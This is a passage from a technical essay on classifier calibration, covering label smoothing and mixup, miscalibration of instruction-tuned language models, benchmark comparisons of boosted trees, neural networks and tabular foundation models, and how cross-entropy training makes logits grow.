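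Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolution suits medical images because it picks out local textures and edges, but they didn't test this. The ultrasound dataset has only 780 images for training, recalibration and testing together, so by Roelofs and colleagues' estimate its test set is too small to reliably detect an error below 10%. The agreement across four datasets is stronger evidence than any single result, but it comes from only two networks of each kind.

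### What might have caused the reversal?

Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data, data augmentation (altering the training images) and regularisation (limiting how closely a network fits its training labels) as possible causes of the underconfidence. They didn't retrain the models with one factor changed at a time, which they say would require large-scale training beyond the scope of their work. Other studies have run smaller experiments of this kind, and the most direct evidence is for training on soft labels, which spread some of the probability over more than one class.

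The simplest version is label smoothing. With $K$ classes and a smoothing rate $\beta$, the label gives the true class a probability of $1-\beta+\beta/K$ and every other class $\beta/K$. If a class has a true probability of $p$ for some input, the prediction with the lowest expected cross-entropy is no longer $p$ but

$$(1-\beta)\,p + \frac{\beta}{K}.$$

With 1,000 classes and a smoothing rate of 0.1, the prediction that minimizes the loss on smoothed labels is about 0.90 for a class with a true probability of 1, and about 0.45 for a class with a true probability of 0.5. A network that fits smoothed labels perfectly is thus underconfident even with unlimited data. With limited data, smoothing may cancel some of the network's overconfidence, and whether the network ends up overconfident or underconfident depends on which effect is larger.

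Ao and colleagues report both overconfidence and underconfidence in ResNet-50, depending on how it was trained. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the network was overconfident when trained with ordinary cross-entropy (ECE 3.8%) and underconfident when trained with label smoothing (ECE 3.1%). On CIFAR-10, label smoothing lowered the ECE from 6.5% to 2.8% but left the network overconfident. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently, made it underconfident on both datasets.

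Minderer and colleagues varied the amount of label smoothing used to train the EfficientNet-B4 network. More smoothing lowered confidence, and some smoothing improved ECE before temperature scaling, but after scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE. Label smoothing shifted confidence much as a temperature does, but the size of the shift was not fitted to held-out data. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the underconfident family in their study, was also the only family trained with label smoothing.

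Mixup, another source of soft labels, trains a network on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportions. *On Mixup Training* (2019) found that both mixup and label smoothing reduced the overconfidence of ImageNet networks. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) reports that blending the images alone doesn't improve calibration, so the blended labels seem to be essential.

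Combining several methods that lower confidence can make predictions underconfident. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) tested label smoothing on ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks and so already tend to be less confident than a single network. On CIFAR-10, smoothing increased the ensembles' ECE, especially at rates of 0.2 or more, and mixup increased it too.

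Recent image models often combine several such techniques. The new generation's advances, according to Hekler and colleagues, include CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels. Soft labels are therefore a plausible cause of the underconfidence in ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, but the experiments that support this used older networks.

The evidence for the other candidates is weaker. In the BiT experiments, increasing the number of pretraining images more than 200-fold had no consistent effect on calibration, but those models learned from labelled images, whereas BEiT and EVA learned by filling in hidden patches. The only evidence on architecture comes from comparisons between models that also differ in how they were trained.

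### Language models as classifiers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so it is a classifier with very many classes. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the letters A to D give a four-class prediction. Smaller language models often become classifiers through training on labelled examples. Ao and colleagues tested three of these on film-review sentiment, and all three were overconfident. DistilBERT, the least accurate, was right 91.1% of the time and must have been almost certain of nearly every answer, because its ECE was 8.0% and complete certainty would have given 8.9%. When labelled data was scarce, Li, Zhou and colleagues found miscalibration under every learning method they tried (*Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*).

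Chatbot models go through two main training stages. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy on huge amounts of text and produces a base model. Instruction tuning then teaches the model to answer requests, first by having it imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and often by then rewarding the answers that people prefer.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. Instruction tuning increased both accuracy and ECE in all six. The average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.19, and then to 0.22 when the questions were in the usual chat format. For Llama 3.1 70B, the total increase was from 0.057 to 0.109. For the much smaller Gemma 3 4B it was from 0.062 to 0.421, about the same as the model's error rate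 of 42%, so this model too was almost certain of nearly every answer. (The paper describes its ECE as covering all four options, but complete certainty would then give only about 0.21, so the figures seem to be for the top answer.)

Open-ended questions gave a similar result. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. In more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step on mathematics problems were underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the sampled answers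 were different.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the good calibration of base models to the training loss. If a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, lowering that confidence would reduce its cross-entropy, and such an easy improvement is likely to happen during pretraining. This argument doesn't apply to training on people's preferences, which doesn't use a proper scoring rule. Among three versions of one Mistral model, the base version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one that also had preference training.

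However, supervised fine-tuning alone can worsen calibration. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that it did so significantly on MMLU, even though it uses cross-entropy. The two results are compatible, because cross-entropy encourages calibration only on data like the training data, and exam questions differ from the example conversations used for fine-tuning. In their experiments, label smoothing during fine-tuning clearly reduced the calibration error of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, but made much less difference to versions with 3 billion and 1 billion.

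## Trained on the same tables, which model is better calibrated today?

The overconfident networks of 2017 classified images and text, while boosted trees are mostly used on tables, so their calibration errors are not directly comparable. Several recent studies train both kinds of model on the same tables. In these studies, tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many other tables, usually have the lowest calibration error. Whether boosted trees or networks trained from scratch on a single table are better calibrated varies by study.

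Neither boosted trees nor neural networks are clearly more accurate on tables. *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (2023) compared 19 algorithms on 176 datasets. On many of them, both did about equally well, or light tuning of the boosted trees mattered more than the choice between trees and networks. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found no dominant kind of model on 3,030 datasets. It scored classifiers by F1, which depends only on the predicted classes, so a model could score well with very poor probabilities.

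### A ranking of 21 classifiers

In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) compared the probabilities produced by 21 classifiers on the two-class tasks of TabArena, a curated collection of real datasets. They split each dataset into five parts and tested the models on each part in turn, after training them on the other four. They ranked the models on every test set from 1 (best) to 21.

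On log loss, TabICL, a foundation model, had the best mean rank, 2.52, and CatBoost came second with 3.79. TabPFN, another foundation model, and the explainable boosting machine were close behind CatBoost. The explainable boosting machine uses boosting to build a sum of simple functions of one or two features. XGBoost, LightGBM and all the networks trained from scratch were more than two ranks further back. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), the plainest kind of deep network, was near the bottom and tended to do worse than a constant predictor, which gives every row the overall frequency of class 1. The order was similar on the Brier score, with TabICL at 2.99 and CatBoost at 3.99.

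Log loss and the Brier score depend on how well a model separates the classes as well as on calibration, so Manokhin and Grønhaug also ranked the models on a measure related to ECE. The constant predictor ranked first, with a mean rank of 3.16, because measures of this kind ignore class separation. The next four were the explainable boosting machine, CatBoost, TabICL and TabPFN. The models with the best log loss were therefore also among the best calibrated, and their lead in log loss doesn't come from class separation alone.

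This ranking only partly supports the good reputation of boosted trees. CatBoost did much better than the MLP, but it also did much better than XGBoost and LightGBM on log loss, and the overall winner was a neural network. The MLP's result is also weak evidence about networks in general, because Manokhin and Grønhaug tuned none of the models and prepared the data identically for all of them, replacing missing values with zeros. Jiang and colleagues warn that a plain MLP can do drastically worse without its own preprocessing, whereas many boosting programs have preprocessing built in. For example, a tree can split on income equally well in dollars or thousands of dollars, but a network multiplies income by a weight, so the scale matters. Manokhin and Grønhaug ran no significance tests, so small differences in rank mean little.

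They then recalibrated every model in five ways, including Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Two less familiar methods did best. Beta calibration adjusts a predicted probability $p$ to

$$\sigma\bigl(a\ln p - b\ln(1-p) + c\bigr),$$

with $a$, $b$ and $c$ fitted to held-out data. If $a = b$, this is Platt scaling on the logit. With different values, it can correct high and low probabilities by different amounts. The Venn-Abers method fits isotonic regression twice for each new case, once with the case added as class 0 and once as class 1, and merges the two resulting probabilities into one.

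Venn-Abers lowered log loss by an average of 14.2% across all models and datasets, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%. Platt scaling helped in only half the cases. CatBoost, TabICL and the explainable boosting machine ranked better on log loss without recalibration, but TabPFN gained from beta calibration. By contrast, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found in 2005 that boosted trees were among the models that gained most from recalibration.

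Manokhin and Grønhaug took the held-out data for recalibration from the training set, so the recalibrated models had fewer training rows. If CatBoost gets worse after recalibration, the cause may be the missing rows and not the correction. Their result shows that recalibrating CatBoost in this way often makes it worse overall, but not that CatBoost has no calibration error to correct.

### What recalibration gains on tables and images

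In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping each trained model fixed and changing only its predictions. Two groups of experiments used tables:

- The TabRepo group has eight kinds of model: XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, two kinds of random forest, logistic regression and two neural networks.
- The TabArena group has eleven recent neural models, most of them foundation models.

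The remaining experiments used image networks, including the older and newer ones from the study by Hekler and colleagues.

For each model and dataset, Berta and colleagues compared the unadjusted model with its recalibrated versions. The unadjusted model's win rate is the share of those versions that it beat on the Brier score. On two-class tasks, the win rate was about 0.5 in the TabRepo group, below 0.5 in the TabArena group and below 0.2 for images. This suggests that models in the mostly tree-based TabRepo group needed recalibration least and image networks needed it most.

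A win rate counts a tiny improvement the same as a large one, and it depends on which corrections are compared. Some corrections made the TabRepo models worse, which raised the unadjusted model's win rate. One was a common version of Platt scaling that applies the sigmoid to the probability instead of the logit. No slope and offset let this version leave already calibrated probabilities unchanged.

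The size of the improvement is more informative. The table shows how much temperature scaling, the simplest correction, reduced ECE and the Brier score on average, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Group | Classes | Experiments | Fall in ECE (percentage points) | Fall in Brier score (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabRepo, mostly trees | 2 | 832 | 0.67 ± 0.63 | 0.24 ± 0.39 |
| TabArena, neural | 2 | 314 | 0.63 ± 0.60 | 0.14 ± 0.24 |
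| Image networks | 2 | 13 | 2.24 ± 1.84 | 2.81 ± 1.45 |
| TabRepo, mostly trees | 3 or more | 520 | 1.12 ± 0.84 | 0.41 ± 0.33 |
| TabArena, neural | 3 or more | 84 | 0.08 ± 0.13 | −0.02 ± 0.03 |
| Image networks | 3 or more | 20 | 8.58 ± 2.90 | 4.09 ± 1.60 |
| ImageNet networks | 1,000 | 8 | 3.20 ± 1.59 | 0.32 ± 0.25 |

On two-class tables, ECE improved by almost the same amount in the mostly tree-based group and the neural group, about two thirds of a percentage point. The difference in their win rates therefore doesn't mean that the networks had larger errors. With three or more classes, ECE improved by over a percentage point in the mostly tree-based group and barely at all in the neural group, the opposite of what their reputations suggest. But the TabRepo group covers 65 such datasets and the TabArena group only eight, so the difference may come from the datasets.

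The image networks gained far more than either tabular group. On the two-class image tasks, temperature scaling lowered log loss by 1.02 on average. The networks' average log loss before scaling must therefore have been at least 1.02, which is worse than the 0.69 a model scores by always answering 0.5. Some of these networks were evidently almost certain of wrong predictions. The neural models in the TabArena group had no comparable problem, so being a neural network isn't enough to produce errors of this size.

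These averages can't show whether XGBoost is better calibrated than a network on the same table, because Berta and colleagues averaged over all the models in each group, and the TabRepo group contains two networks as well as the trees. They have published every model's predictions, so the different kinds of model could be compared separately.

### Why foundation models might be well calibrated

A tabular foundation model such as TabPFN is pretrained on a huge number of tables, most or all of them synthetic. Some rows in each table have their labels hidden. The network takes all the rows as input and learns to predict the hidden labels by minimizing cross-entropy. To classify rows in a new table, the user gives the model those rows along with the labelled training rows, and the model predicts the labels without any change to its weights.

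In ordinary training, a network can lower its loss by memorising the labels in its one table. A foundation model can't do this in the same way, because its loss always concerns labels that it hasn't seen. Write $D$ for the labelled rows, $x$ for a new row, $y$ for its label and $\theta$ for the random process that generated the table. Over all the synthetic tables, the prediction with the lowest expected cross-entropy is

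$$P(y \mid x, D) = \int P(y \mid x, \theta)\,P(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta.$$

In *Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models*, Tanna, Desai and colleagues (2026) describe tabular foundation models as approximating an average over all the processes that could have generated the table, with more weight on those that explain the labelled rows well.

This helps calibration when data is scarce. Suppose three training rows are identical and all belong to class 1. A model that minimises cross-entropy on those rows alone predicts a probability of 1 for the next such row. But if every true frequency between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand, the average above gives (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8. Over many tables generated this way, class 1 would occur 80% of the time after three such rows.

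This may not carry over to real tables, which may differ from the synthetic ones, and a network may not learn the average accurately. In *TabReliBench*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on 160 real classification datasets. They compared eleven foundation models with XGBoost, with an older Bayesian method that also adds up small trees, and with RealMLP, an improved MLP that Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart, in *Better by default*, found competitive with boosted trees. XGBoost and RealMLP were each tested with fixed settings and after tuning over 50 configurations.

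All eleven foundation models had better mean ranks than every other method on accuracy and the Brier score. All except an early version of TabDPT also had better mean ranks on two versions of ECE, one for the top class and one averaged over all classes. LimiX-2 had the best accuracy of the foundation models, but it didn't have the best ECE on either version.

The comparison slightly favoured the foundation models. They used all the training rows, while XGBoost and RealMLP set aside a fifth of them to decide when to stop training. The program also gave XGBoost categories as plain numbers, which can make them harder to use. Each foundation model also averaged eight runs, which can change calibration, but Zhao and colleagues ruled this out as the explanation for the foundation models' advantage. When they increased the number of runs from one to 32, the class-averaged ECE improved for only five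 of the eleven models.

The datasets came from OpenML, a public repository that, according to Tanna and colleagues, overlaps with the pretraining data of several foundation models. A model pretrained on a test table could look more accurate and better calibrated than it would be on new data.

Tanna and colleagues report the average ECE of six foundation models on TabArena. Five had values between 0.024 and 0.026, and the sixth, OrionMSP, had 0.042. When they temperature-scaled each model and then averaged the predictions, the ECE was 0.027, worse than five of the six single models. This fits the evidence from *CalArena* that recent tabular networks have little to gain from recalibration, but it doesn't show that temperature scaling failed, because averaging also changes the confidences.

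### Calibration errors side by side

Two studies report ECE for boosted trees, an MLP and TabPFN on the same tasks. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) used 29 general classification datasets. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained network computes from inputs such as images or text. Any classifier can be trained on embeddings by treating each number as a table column. The study compared embeddings with small, medium and large numbers of columns.

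| Data | XGBoost | CatBoost | MLP | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 datasets, seconds per dataset | – | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.042 |
| 29 datasets, about four hours per dataset | – | 0.057 | 0.059 | – |
| Embeddings, few columns | 0.083 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.031 |
| Embeddings, medium | 0.066 | 0.192 | 0.079 | 0.035 |
| Embeddings, many columns | 0.065 | 0.207 | 0.072 | 0.038 |

TabPFN has the lowest ECE in every comparison that includes it. Real-TabPFN, the version named in the first study's title, was further pretrained on real tables and reached 0.040 on the 29 datasets. *TabTune* (2025), which describes a software library for foundation models, reports similar figures, with ECE below 0.05 for TabPFN and often above 0.08 for boosted trees and other tree ensembles. Some of its authors also develop OrionMSP, another foundation model.

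The evidence is much less clear when comparing boosted trees with the MLP. On the 29 datasets, CatBoost's ECE was 0.002 to 0.005 lower than the MLP's, which is too little to count as a real difference, and the two MLP figures come from different implementations. On the embeddings, XGBoost was better calibrated than the MLP, but the gap shrank from 0.043 with few columns to 0.007 with many. CatBoost did about as badly as the MLP with few columns and far worse with more. These results also varied a great deal. With few columns, XGBoost scored 0.083 ± 0.074 and the MLP scored 0.126 ± 0.144.

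CatBoost ranked near the top for calibration in the 21-classifier comparison but was the worst of four models on the embeddings, a different kind of table. At least some of its predictions on the embeddings must have been underconfident. With many columns, its ECE of 0.207 was too high for it to have been overconfident throughout, because its average accuracy of 83.0% would then have limited its ECE to 0.170.

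On the embeddings, higher accuracy also did not always come with better calibration. With few columns, the MLP was more accurate than XGBoost (79.5% compared with 74.7%), but its log loss was much higher (1.10 compared with 0.80). With many columns, the MLP was better on both measures. XGBoost was therefore the better choice only when there were few columns and the user needed probabilities rather than just the predicted class.

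On the 29 datasets, the quick MLP had a log loss of 0.493 and the quick CatBoost 0.404, a gap of 0.089. Recalibration would probably remove only a small part of this gap, because the two models had nearly the same ECE and CatBoost separated the classes better. In the TabRepo group of *CalArena*, which used different datasets, temperature scaling lowered the log loss on two-class tasks by only 0.013 on average, about a seventh of the gap.

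The second MLP had almost the same ECE as the first but a log loss of 0.764. A few very confident mistakes could explain the higher log loss. If one prediction in fifty gives the true class a probability of one in a million, the log loss rises by 0.28 but the ECE changes very little. Two networks with the same ECE can therefore differ greatly in how much recalibration would help them.

### Medical and credit data

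Medical studies often report a calibration slope, which is the slope that Platt scaling would fit to the model's logits on the test data. A slope of 1 means the logits have the right scale. A slope below 1 indicates overconfidence, and a slope above 1 indicates underconfidence. Two studies of several tree models found errors in opposite directions.

| Model | Drug-resistant infections in intensive care | Mortality in a US health survey |
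|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 2.41 | 0.77 |
| LightGBM | 1.08 | 0.50 |
| CatBoost | 1.46 | – |
| Random forest | 1.41 | 1.06 |
| Logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The infection figures come from *Prediction of vancomycin-resistant phenotype in ICU-onset sterile-site Enterococcus-positive cultures*, whose logistic regression penalized large weights. The mortality figures come from *Toward practical screening of mortality risk*. XGBoost was strongly underconfident in the first study and overconfident in the second. Ignoring the offset, a slope of 2.41 means a predicted risk of 60% should have been 73%. LightGBM's slope of 0.50 in the mortality study means a predicted risk of 90% should have been about 75%.

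In the infection study, the confidence intervals for XGBoost, CatBoost and the random forest exclude 1. LightGBM's runs from 0.83 to 1.41, so its error could have been in either direction. Neither study compared these models with a neural network, so they can't show which kind of model is better calibrated. They show that boosted trees can be badly calibrated on real medical data without recalibration, and that the choice of program doesn't determine the direction of the error.

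*A TyG–UHR-based machine learning model for screening lean MAFLD* tested eight models, including an MLP, on screening for fatty liver disease in lean people. Recalibration lowered every model's Brier score and log loss. XGBoost then had the lowest of both, with an ECE of about 0.007. But its accuracy was 99.2%, so the low ECE is only weak evidence of good calibration.

Calibration matters in credit scoring because lenders use the probability of default to set prices and capital reserves. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. Two foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results over a range of measures, with the largest gains on small datasets and where defaults were rare. This agrees with the general benchmarks, but an average over many measures doesn't show whether these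 two models are also the best calibrated.

### Task, tuning, sample size and number of classes

Zhao and colleagues found that most of the variation in the foundation models' scores came from the dataset, rather than from the model or from particular combinations of the two. These combinations mattered more for calibration than for accuracy, so a model with a low ECE on one table may well have a higher ECE than its rivals on another. This is one reason to distrust conclusions from a single medical or credit dataset.

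Datasets with more class overlap tended to have lower accuracy and higher ECE. Zhao and colleagues measured overlap by how often neighbouring rows have different labels, and found a rank correlation of 0.64 with top-class ECE. Part of this correlation may be a measurement effect. Outcomes vary more when the true probabilities are near 0.5 than when they are near 1, so chance alone produces a larger ECE on datasets with more overlap.

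The same caution applies to sample size. Zhao and colleagues found lower ECE on datasets with more training rows. This may not mean that more training data improves calibration, because they split each dataset evenly between training and testing, and a larger test set also lowers measured ECE. With 15 bins of equal size, a perfectly calibrated model that gives every prediction a confidence close to 0.8 would have an average ECE of about 0.04 on 1,000 test rows and just under 0.02 on 5,000. The best models have similar ECE on real tables, so much of the ECE in such comparisons may be noise.

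This kind of noise affects all models tested on the same rows, so it distorts the size of their measured errors more than their ranking. It also makes ratios misleading, and a model with an ECE of 0.04 may not have twice the true error of one with an ECE of 0.02.

Tuning can change calibration too. The models on the 29 datasets and on the two-class tasks in *CalArena* were tuned for ROC-AUC, the probability that a random row of class 1 gets a higher score than a random row of class 0. Doubling every logit makes a model more confident but leaves ROC-AUC unchanged, so tuning for ROC-AUC does nothing to prevent miscalibration. In *Real-TabPFN*, the CatBoost that ran for about four hours per dataset had a better ROC-AUC than the quick one (0.920 vs. 0.913) but a slightly worse ECE.

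The neural models in the TabArena group of *CalArena* fit this explanation. Temperature scaling lowered their ECE by 0.63 percentage points on two-class tasks, where Berta and colleagues selected settings by ROC-AUC, but by only 0.08 points on tasks with more classes, where they selected by log loss. However, the two sets of tasks used different datasets, and the TabRepo group showed no such pattern. The two criteria diverged more clearly when Tanna and colleagues combined six foundation models through logistic regression. The combination ranked first of twelve methods on ROC-AUC but second to last on log loss.

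Tuning for ROC-AUC explains at most part of the foundation models' advantage. They also had an advantage in *TabReliBench*, which used cross-entropy on held-out rows to choose the settings and stopping points for XGBoost and RealMLP.

The number of classes seems to matter most for images. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of image networks by 2.2 percentage points on two-class tasks and by 8.6 on tasks with more classes, though again on different datasets. Even the two-class reduction is more than three times as large as the one for neural models on two-class tables. The number of classes therefore explains part of the difference between image networks and tabular models, but probably not all of it.

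## How does training on cross-entropy push a network towards certainty?

The overconfident image networks of 2017 were trained on cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, but this doesn't prevent overconfidence, because such a rule favours the true probabilities only on average over the true distribution. Training minimises the average over a finite set of examples, each with a single label that counts as certain. Rahimi, Mensink and colleagues (2020) note in *Post-hoc Calibration of Neural Networks by g-Layers* that a network that reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy on the training set is calibrated on that set. If the network can fit every label, this means 100% confidence and 100% accuracy. On new examples the confidence stays high, but the accuracy is lower.

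### A loss with no finite minimum

Take a problem with two classes, and call the logit in favour of an example's true class its margin. A positive margin means a correct prediction. The log loss on an example with margin $m$ is

$$\ln(1+e^{-m}).$$

A margin of 2 gives a loss of 0.127. Doubling all the weights in the network's last layer doubles every logit, which raises this margin to 4 and cuts the loss to 0.018. The confidence rises from 0.88 to 0.98, but no predicted class changes. If every training example has a positive margin, doubling the logits lowers the loss on all of them, and each further doubling brings the loss closer to zero, though no finite weights reach it. This no longer holds if the network misclassifies even one training example, because doubling a margin of −2 raises the loss on that example from 2.13 to 4.02.

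A training set is separable if some setting of the weights gives every example a positive margin. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast the weights grow in the simplest case, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent with small fixed steps and no weight decay. After $t$ steps the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\ln t + \rho(t).$$

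Here $\hat{w}$ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. It defines the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, the same one that a support vector machine finds. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets, so the first term eventually dominates.

The growth is logarithmic because the gradient shrinks as the margins grow. On an example with a large margin $m$, the gradient is proportional to about $e^{-m}$, so $m$ grows at a rate proportional to $e^{-m}$, which makes it $\ln t$ plus a constant. Going from 1,000 steps to a million adds about 7 to the smallest margins, and so does going from a million to a billion. The training loss falls in proportion to $1/t$. The direction of the weights, which determines the predicted classes, converges far more slowly, with an error that shrinks like $1/\ln t$. Late in training,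 the logits keep growing while the boundary is still improving slightly.

If a new example is on the wrong side of the final boundary, its margin becomes more and more negative and its loss grows in proportion to $\ln t$. Soudry and colleagues proved that one such example in a validation set is enough to make the validation loss grow without limit. The error rate can fall at the same time, as they showed with a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without regularisation.

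| Epoch | Size of last-layer weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.9% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the error rate fell by over a quarter. If the wrong predictions account for nearly all of the final loss, their average loss is about 13, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a million for the true class.

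The theorem covers much less than this experiment. Soudry and colleagues extended it to several classes, and to a single layer of a deep network under restrictive conditions. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the result about the direction to linear networks of any depth. Other training algorithms can behave differently. In one example, Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, also classified every training point correctly but settled on a different boundary.

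Weight decay keeps the weights from growing without limit, because it penalizes large weights and so gives the total loss a finite minimum. This may explain why more weight decay improved calibration in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

Boosting has the same tendency once the trees separate the training rows. But AdaBoost's steps need not shrink as the loss falls, because it rescales the row weights in every round. That would fit the roughly linear growth in scores that Mease and colleagues measured.

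### Why log loss can rise while accuracy improves

Suppose that 80% of the cases in some group are positive, and that nothing in the data distinguishes them from the other 20%. A network that predicts 0.8 for every case has a log loss of 0.50, while one that predicts 0.99 has a log loss of 0.93. Both classify every case as positive, so both are right 80% of the time. Almost all of the second network's loss comes from the negative cases, each of which has a loss of 4.6.

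Now suppose that further training raises the accuracy from 80% to 85% but also raises the confidence from 0.8 to 0.99. The network makes a quarter fewer mistakes, yet its log loss rises from 0.50 to 0.70. Correcting the confidence to 0.85 would bring the loss down to 0.42, so the refinement error has fallen from 0.50 to 0.42, while the calibration error has risen from 0 to 0.28. A network can therefore still be learning something useful while its test loss rises.

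In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) looked for this pattern in a 50-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. After epoch 150, when they reduced the size of the training steps, the test loss and the ECE both rose. The loss rose only on misclassified images and kept falling on correctly classified ones. The network was becoming more confident in both its right and wrong predictions, as expected if its logits were growing overall.

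Overconfidence increases log loss more when the labels are noisy. In a group where 98% of cases are positive, raising the prediction from 0.98 to 0.99 adds only 0.004 to the loss. In a group where 80% are positive, raising it from 0.8 to 0.99 adds 0.43. On a noisy tabular dataset, held-out loss climbs steeply once confidence gets too high, and a training program that monitors it will stop early. On a clean image dataset, the same level of confidence barely affects the loss, and accuracy may still be improving, so there is more reason to continue training.

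Noise can also prevent a network from separating the training data. If ten rows have identical features and eight are positive, the loss on them is lowest at a prediction of 0.8, a logit of 1.39. However, this only limits the logits for rows that the network can't tell apart. Real tables often have enough features to make every row unique, and a large network may then fit the noise as well. In that case more noise means worse overconfidence, as it did for LogitBoost in the simulations by Mease and colleagues. Logits may grow less on noisy tables than on clean images, but probably only if training stops before the network fits the noise.

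### When to stop training

In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues tracked the calibration and refinement errors of an 18-layer ResNet during training on CIFAR-10. After each epoch they fitted a temperature to the validation data and took the log loss that remained as an estimate of the refinement error. The calibration error reached its minimum first and then rose while the refinement error was still falling. The total loss was lowest at an epoch in between, when the network was already past its best calibration but had not reached its best refinement. (Berta and colleagues turned off weight decay in this run to make the effect larger.)

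Temperature scaling can correct the calibration error after training but leaves the refinement error of a typical network unchanged. One proposal is therefore to choose the epoch with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling, and then use the scaled network. The table compares this rule with the usual one by test log loss after temperature scaling, averaged over ten runs.

| Network | Data | Chosen by validation loss | Chosen by loss after scaling |
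|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18 | House numbers | 0.120 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| WideResNet | House numbers | 0.109 | 0.109 |

On CIFAR-100, the new rule lowered the log loss of both networks by about 3% and hardly changed their accuracy. The ECE after scaling fell from about 0.02 to 0.016. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of both networks rose by about half a percentage point, but the differences in log loss were not much larger than the uncertainty in the averages. The rule brought essentially no gain on the house numbers. Stopping on validation loss is a compromise, but in these experiments it did little harm once temperature scaling had corrected the confidence.

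Berta and colleagues tested XGBoost, a plain MLP and RealMLP on 196 tabular datasets. For all three models, log loss reached its minimum first on average. Log loss after temperature scaling reached its minimum later, and accuracy peaked later still. Boosted trees therefore also tend to become overconfident before they stop improving at separating the classes.

On the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 rows, the new rule lowered the log loss in most cases. On smaller datasets the results varied too much to show a clear advantage, probably because a temperature fitted to a small validation set is unreliable. Stopping training based on accuracy often gave a poor log loss even after temperature scaling. Berta and colleagues did not compare noisy datasets with clean ones, so their results don't show whether noise limits how much the logits can grow.

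They also studied a simplified problem in which each class has a Gaussian distribution and the classifier is linear. The refinement error then depends only on the direction of the weight vector, while the calibration error also depends on its length. The calibration error is zero when the length matches how well the direction separates the classes. A longer vector makes the classifier overconfident, and a shorter one makes it underconfident. Temperature scaling changes only the length, so in this problem it can remove all the calibration error.

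As Berta and colleagues weakened the penalty on large weights in this simplified problem, the calibration error usually reached its minimum first if most features were equally informative. If only a few of many features were informative, the refinement error reached its minimum first. In that second case, the classifier with the lowest total loss would still have weights that are too small and would be underconfident. The problem therefore gives no general reason to expect a model chosen by validation loss to be overconfident.

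A more radical way to separate the two goals is to train a different part of the network for each. The method in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) first trains the network to place examples of the same class close together, then freezes it and trains a classifier on its outputs with a calibration loss.

### Losses that weaken the push towards certainty

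If growing logits cause overconfidence, a loss that limits or slows their growth should reduce it. Label smoothing limits that growth directly. With ten classes and a smoothing rate of 0.1, the loss on a training example is lowest when the logit of the true class is 4.5 above each of the others, and any larger gap raises the loss.

In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found that label smoothing reduced the ECE from 0.150 to 0.024 for a ResNet on CIFAR-100, from 0.071 to 0.035 for an ImageNet network, and from 0.056 to 0.019 for an English-to-German translation model. Temperature scaling of the networks trained without smoothing gave slightly lower ECEs of 0.021, 0.022 and 0.018.

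Focal loss slows the growth. If $p$ is the probability given to the true class, it multiplies the log loss by a factor that shrinks as $p$ rises:

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\ln p.$$

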